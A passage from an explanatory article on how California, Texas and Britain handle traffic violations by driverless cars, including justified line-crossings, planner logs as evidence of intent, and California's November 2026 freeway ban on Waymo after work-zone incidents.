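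A restriction can reduce the number of cars, the hours they run, or the roads and weather they drive in. The DMV can also require a person in each car. It normally gives 30 days' written notice before suspending or revoking a permit, but it can act at once if the cars pose an imminent hazard.

Phil Koopman, the safety researcher who criticised Tesla's rolling stops, told Speedway Media that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large technology company, while a documented record of violations lets the DMV act on patterns. This matters especially for deliberate violations, because a company can treat a fine as a price but can't do the same with losing access to a city. If waiting behind a van costs a taxi company $5 in lost business and the fine for crossing the line is $300, crossing is profitable as long as police catch fewer than one crossing in 60.

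But the DMV is unlikely to restrict a fleet for sometimes going around delivery vans, so a notice for a minor violation that the company has chosen may have no consequence. State Senator Dave Cortese told CBS News, in *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*, that the new rules may not change much about how companies operate in the short term. He has proposed stricter ones.

News reports on the DMV's largest action so far, a freeway ban in November 2026, don't say how many notices police have issued or connect the ban to any of them. Once totals are available, they should be easier to interpret than NHTSA's complaint counts because companies now have to report their mileage to the DMV every quarter, although the number of notices will still depend on where police are.

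### Room for a justified violation

Suppose a driverless car swerves across a solid line to avoid a child who has run out from between parked cars. An officer who saw only the swerve could issue a notice, but the regulation doesn't require one, so an officer who also saw the child could decide not to.

The form has no required entry for why the car crossed the line. Under the statute, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company may contest "the nature or occurrence of an alleged violation". Arguing that the car never crossed the line clearly falls under "occurrence". Arguing that it had to cross might fall under "nature", particularly if the company claims that traffic law permitted the manoeuvre, but the statute doesn't list necessity as a defence.

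The regulation on notices also provides no hearing where a company could argue that a violation was justified. Hearings are for companies whose permits the DMV has refused, restricted, suspended or revoked, and by then the question is usually whether the fleet is dangerous. A company with a good reason for one swerve would have to persuade the DMV during its review. Groveman's words "if any" allow the DMV to conclude that nothing needs fixing.

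This informal arrangement probably works for emergencies, which are rare and easy to sympathise with, but it is less suitable for the broken-down van. A thousand human drivers who each cross the line once have at most one ticket each, but if a thousand cars in a fleet do it, one company has a thousand violations on its record, all from the same reasoning in the software. The DMV could read that as repeated noncompliance or as a consistent policy that it might approve, and the regulation on notices doesn't specify how to choose.

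### What the company would have to show

To defend the swerve, the company has to prove that braking would not have been enough. Suppose the car was travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when the child appeared 12 m ahead. Braking at 7 m/s², it would have needed about 16 m to stop, so it would have hit the child at about 7.5 m/s.

The DMV can require the data behind such a calculation, including the car's speed and acceleration, the braking and steering commands, the distance to anything in the car's path, and camera footage marked with the objects the car was tracking.

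The same data can undermine the defence. If the footage shows that the child was visible three seconds earlier, when the car was 57 m away, then the car had plenty of room to stop and had to swerve only because it failed to slow down. The record therefore has to begin well before the emergency.

The regulations leave a gap in the data that companies must keep. They require each car to record at least 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision, and the company must keep that data for three years. This requirement doesn't apply when a car swerves and avoids a collision. The audio and video that the DMV specifically mentions for notices start when the officer begins the traffic stop, after the violation is over. Because a notice without a stop can arrive three days later, a careful company would save the data whenever its car crosses a solid line, without waiting for a notice.

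### Would a logged ranking explain the violation or prove intent?

Everything on the DMV's list describes what the car sensed and did. A planner that ranks rules could add why it chose one trajectory over another. For the child and the van, its log might contain these entries:

| Situation | Option | Speed at impact | Time over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child in the road | Brake in lane | 7.5 m/s | 0 s | Does not matter |
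| Child in the road | Brake and cross (chosen) | No impact | 2 s | Does not matter |
| Broken-down van | Wait | No impact | 0 s | 30 minutes |
| Broken-down van | Cross (chosen) | No impact | 6 s | None |

In the first case, the log supports the company's defence, because the car crossed the line to protect someone. In the second, the log shows that the car recognised the line, had a safe and lawful alternative, and crossed to save time. Both violations are deliberate, because the car selected them as designed. Proving intent therefore rules out the excuse that the car misread the road, but it doesn't establish that the company did anything wrong.

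A California notice doesn't require proof of intent. The log would matter more when the DMV decides on a remedy. If the log shows that the car recognised the line and crossed it because progress outranked lane keeping, the DMV has to decide whether to accept that ranking.

The log records the impact speed that the planner predicted, which may be wrong, and only the options that it considered. Halder and colleagues' planner sometimes missed the best trajectory, so a log that lists no safe, lawful alternative doesn't prove that none existed. An investigator would also need the raw sensor data to work out independently what the car could have done.

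A network trained on human driving may have no ranking of rules to log. The company could use another program to generate a plausible explanation afterward, but this would be weak evidence unless changing the supposed reason also changed what the car did. For example, if the explanation is that the car left its lane to avoid a child, the car should stay in its lane in a simulation of the same scene without the child.

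Using logs as evidence of intent could also discourage companies from keeping them. A company with a written ranking of its rules would give investigators evidence that it had chosen to break the law, while a competitor using a network it can't explain could call the same behaviour an error. To fix this, a company that claims a violation was justified should have to prove it. If it can't show why its car crossed the line, the DMV should respond as it would to any unexplained violation, which it can reasonably treat as a fault that may happen again.

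California already gives companies a reason not to falsify such records. The DMV can suspend a permit over incorrect or misleading information in any submission, and can do so immediately if a company misrepresents the safety of its system.

### The freeway ban of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymos entered a closed work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state.

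The DMV announced the decision on 17 November. It found that the freeway operation posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones with workers, vehicles and equipment, according to the statement quoted in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). The DMV also cited the incident with the patrol cars, but in the quoted statement it based its finding of a hazard on the work zones.

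The California DMV seems to have blocked Waymo from freeways because its cars had driven into work zones before. On 18 May, seven Waymos drove into closed lanes in the Bay Area, after which the company stopped freeway rides and updated its software. At the end of July, it announced that the rides would return, starting in Phoenix, with the Bay Area to follow within days, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026). The cars were entering work zones again little more than three months after the company thought it had solved the problem. The DMV stressed that the new incidents came after corrective action, as CBS News reports in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

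*Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), Freedom Bunker's repost of another outlet's story, reports that in the patrol-car incident the California Highway Patrol was clearing debris from the road, and several officers had to block the Waymo with their cars. It also reports that the patrol had no contact with the company about the incident. The new rules require companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, and to start directing their cars out of an area within two minutes of an official's electronic message. Those times may be short enough for a fire on a city street. But at 60 mph a car covers half a mile in 30 seconds and two miles in two minutes, so on a freeway it has to recognize and respond to patrol cars without the company's help.

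Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and called them "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. In a later recall, Waymo counted eleven closed-lane incidents in the 40 days from 1 October, or about one for every 260,000 trips at the half a million trips a week that it reports. That rate makes the description defensible for Waymo's driving as a whole, but it is a poor measure of how often a Waymo that reaches a closed freeway lane drives into it, because most of those trips probably never came near one. People work on foot in these zones, and a car that enters at freeway speed could kill several of them, so the DMV didn't have to wait for such a crash before acting.

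Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which the order did not require. It kept testing there and elsewhere with trained staff behind the wheel, and rides on ordinary streets continued.

An order of this kind takes effect immediately, and the DMV set no end date for it. The company has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request, but requesting one doesn't suspend the order. The company can get the order lifted faster by submitting data showing that the problem is fixed. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

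The DMV could have imposed a much broader restriction. It can also immediately suspend any car with an open federal recall of its driving system. Eight days after the freeway ban, Waymo recalled its whole driverless fleet over closed freeway lanes, without yet having a remedy. On a plain reading, this would have let the DMV take every Waymo in the state off the road, but the DMV restricted only freeway driving, where the danger was. As of 30 November, when Rivers wrote about the recalls, there was no report that the ban had ended.

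The case also shows that the DMV's strongest power depends little on notices or intent. Seven cars entering closed lanes in May and three in November were enough for the DMV to use it, without proof that Waymo had designed the cars to do so or that they had failed to recognise the closures.

### Texas and Britain

Texas law treats the automated driving system as the operator, so police can issue an ordinary citation to the car's owner or the authorised company even when there is no driver to cite.

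A company that receives a citation can presumably contest it as a human driver would, and a court may be a better place to defend a justified violation than California's review. If the company's car crossed a line to avoid a child, a judge could hear the evidence and dismiss the citation. But, as Koopman pointed out, an ordinary traffic fine is trivial for such a company. A court that hears one case at a time also won't ask why the same software did the same thing in a hundred other places.

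Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a self-driving car for road use only if a company takes responsibility for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, is then generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. That person must still make sure the car is insured, for example, and becomes an ordinary driver again after taking over. A car that needs nobody in the seat must have a licensed operator.

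If an authorised car runs a red light, the company faces regulatory sanctions instead of a driver's penalty points. The government can order the company to correct the problem, fine it, make it put things right for people who suffered from the violation, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. This gives the British regulator a middle step between doing nothing and restricting the fleet, which California's notice does not provide.

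To qualify for authorisation under the Act, a car must be able to drive with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. This leaves room for the occasional violation, including one that prevents a crash, but the standard doesn't specify which rules a car may break or how much risk is acceptable. A company that designed its cars to cross solid lines for convenience would have trouble calling the risk low, because the cars would commit the infraction every time the conditions arose.

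British companies will also have a stronger reason than Californian ones to keep honest records, because the Act makes it a crime to misstate or withhold information relevant to a car's safety. None of this has been fully tested on the road. The government was aiming to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.
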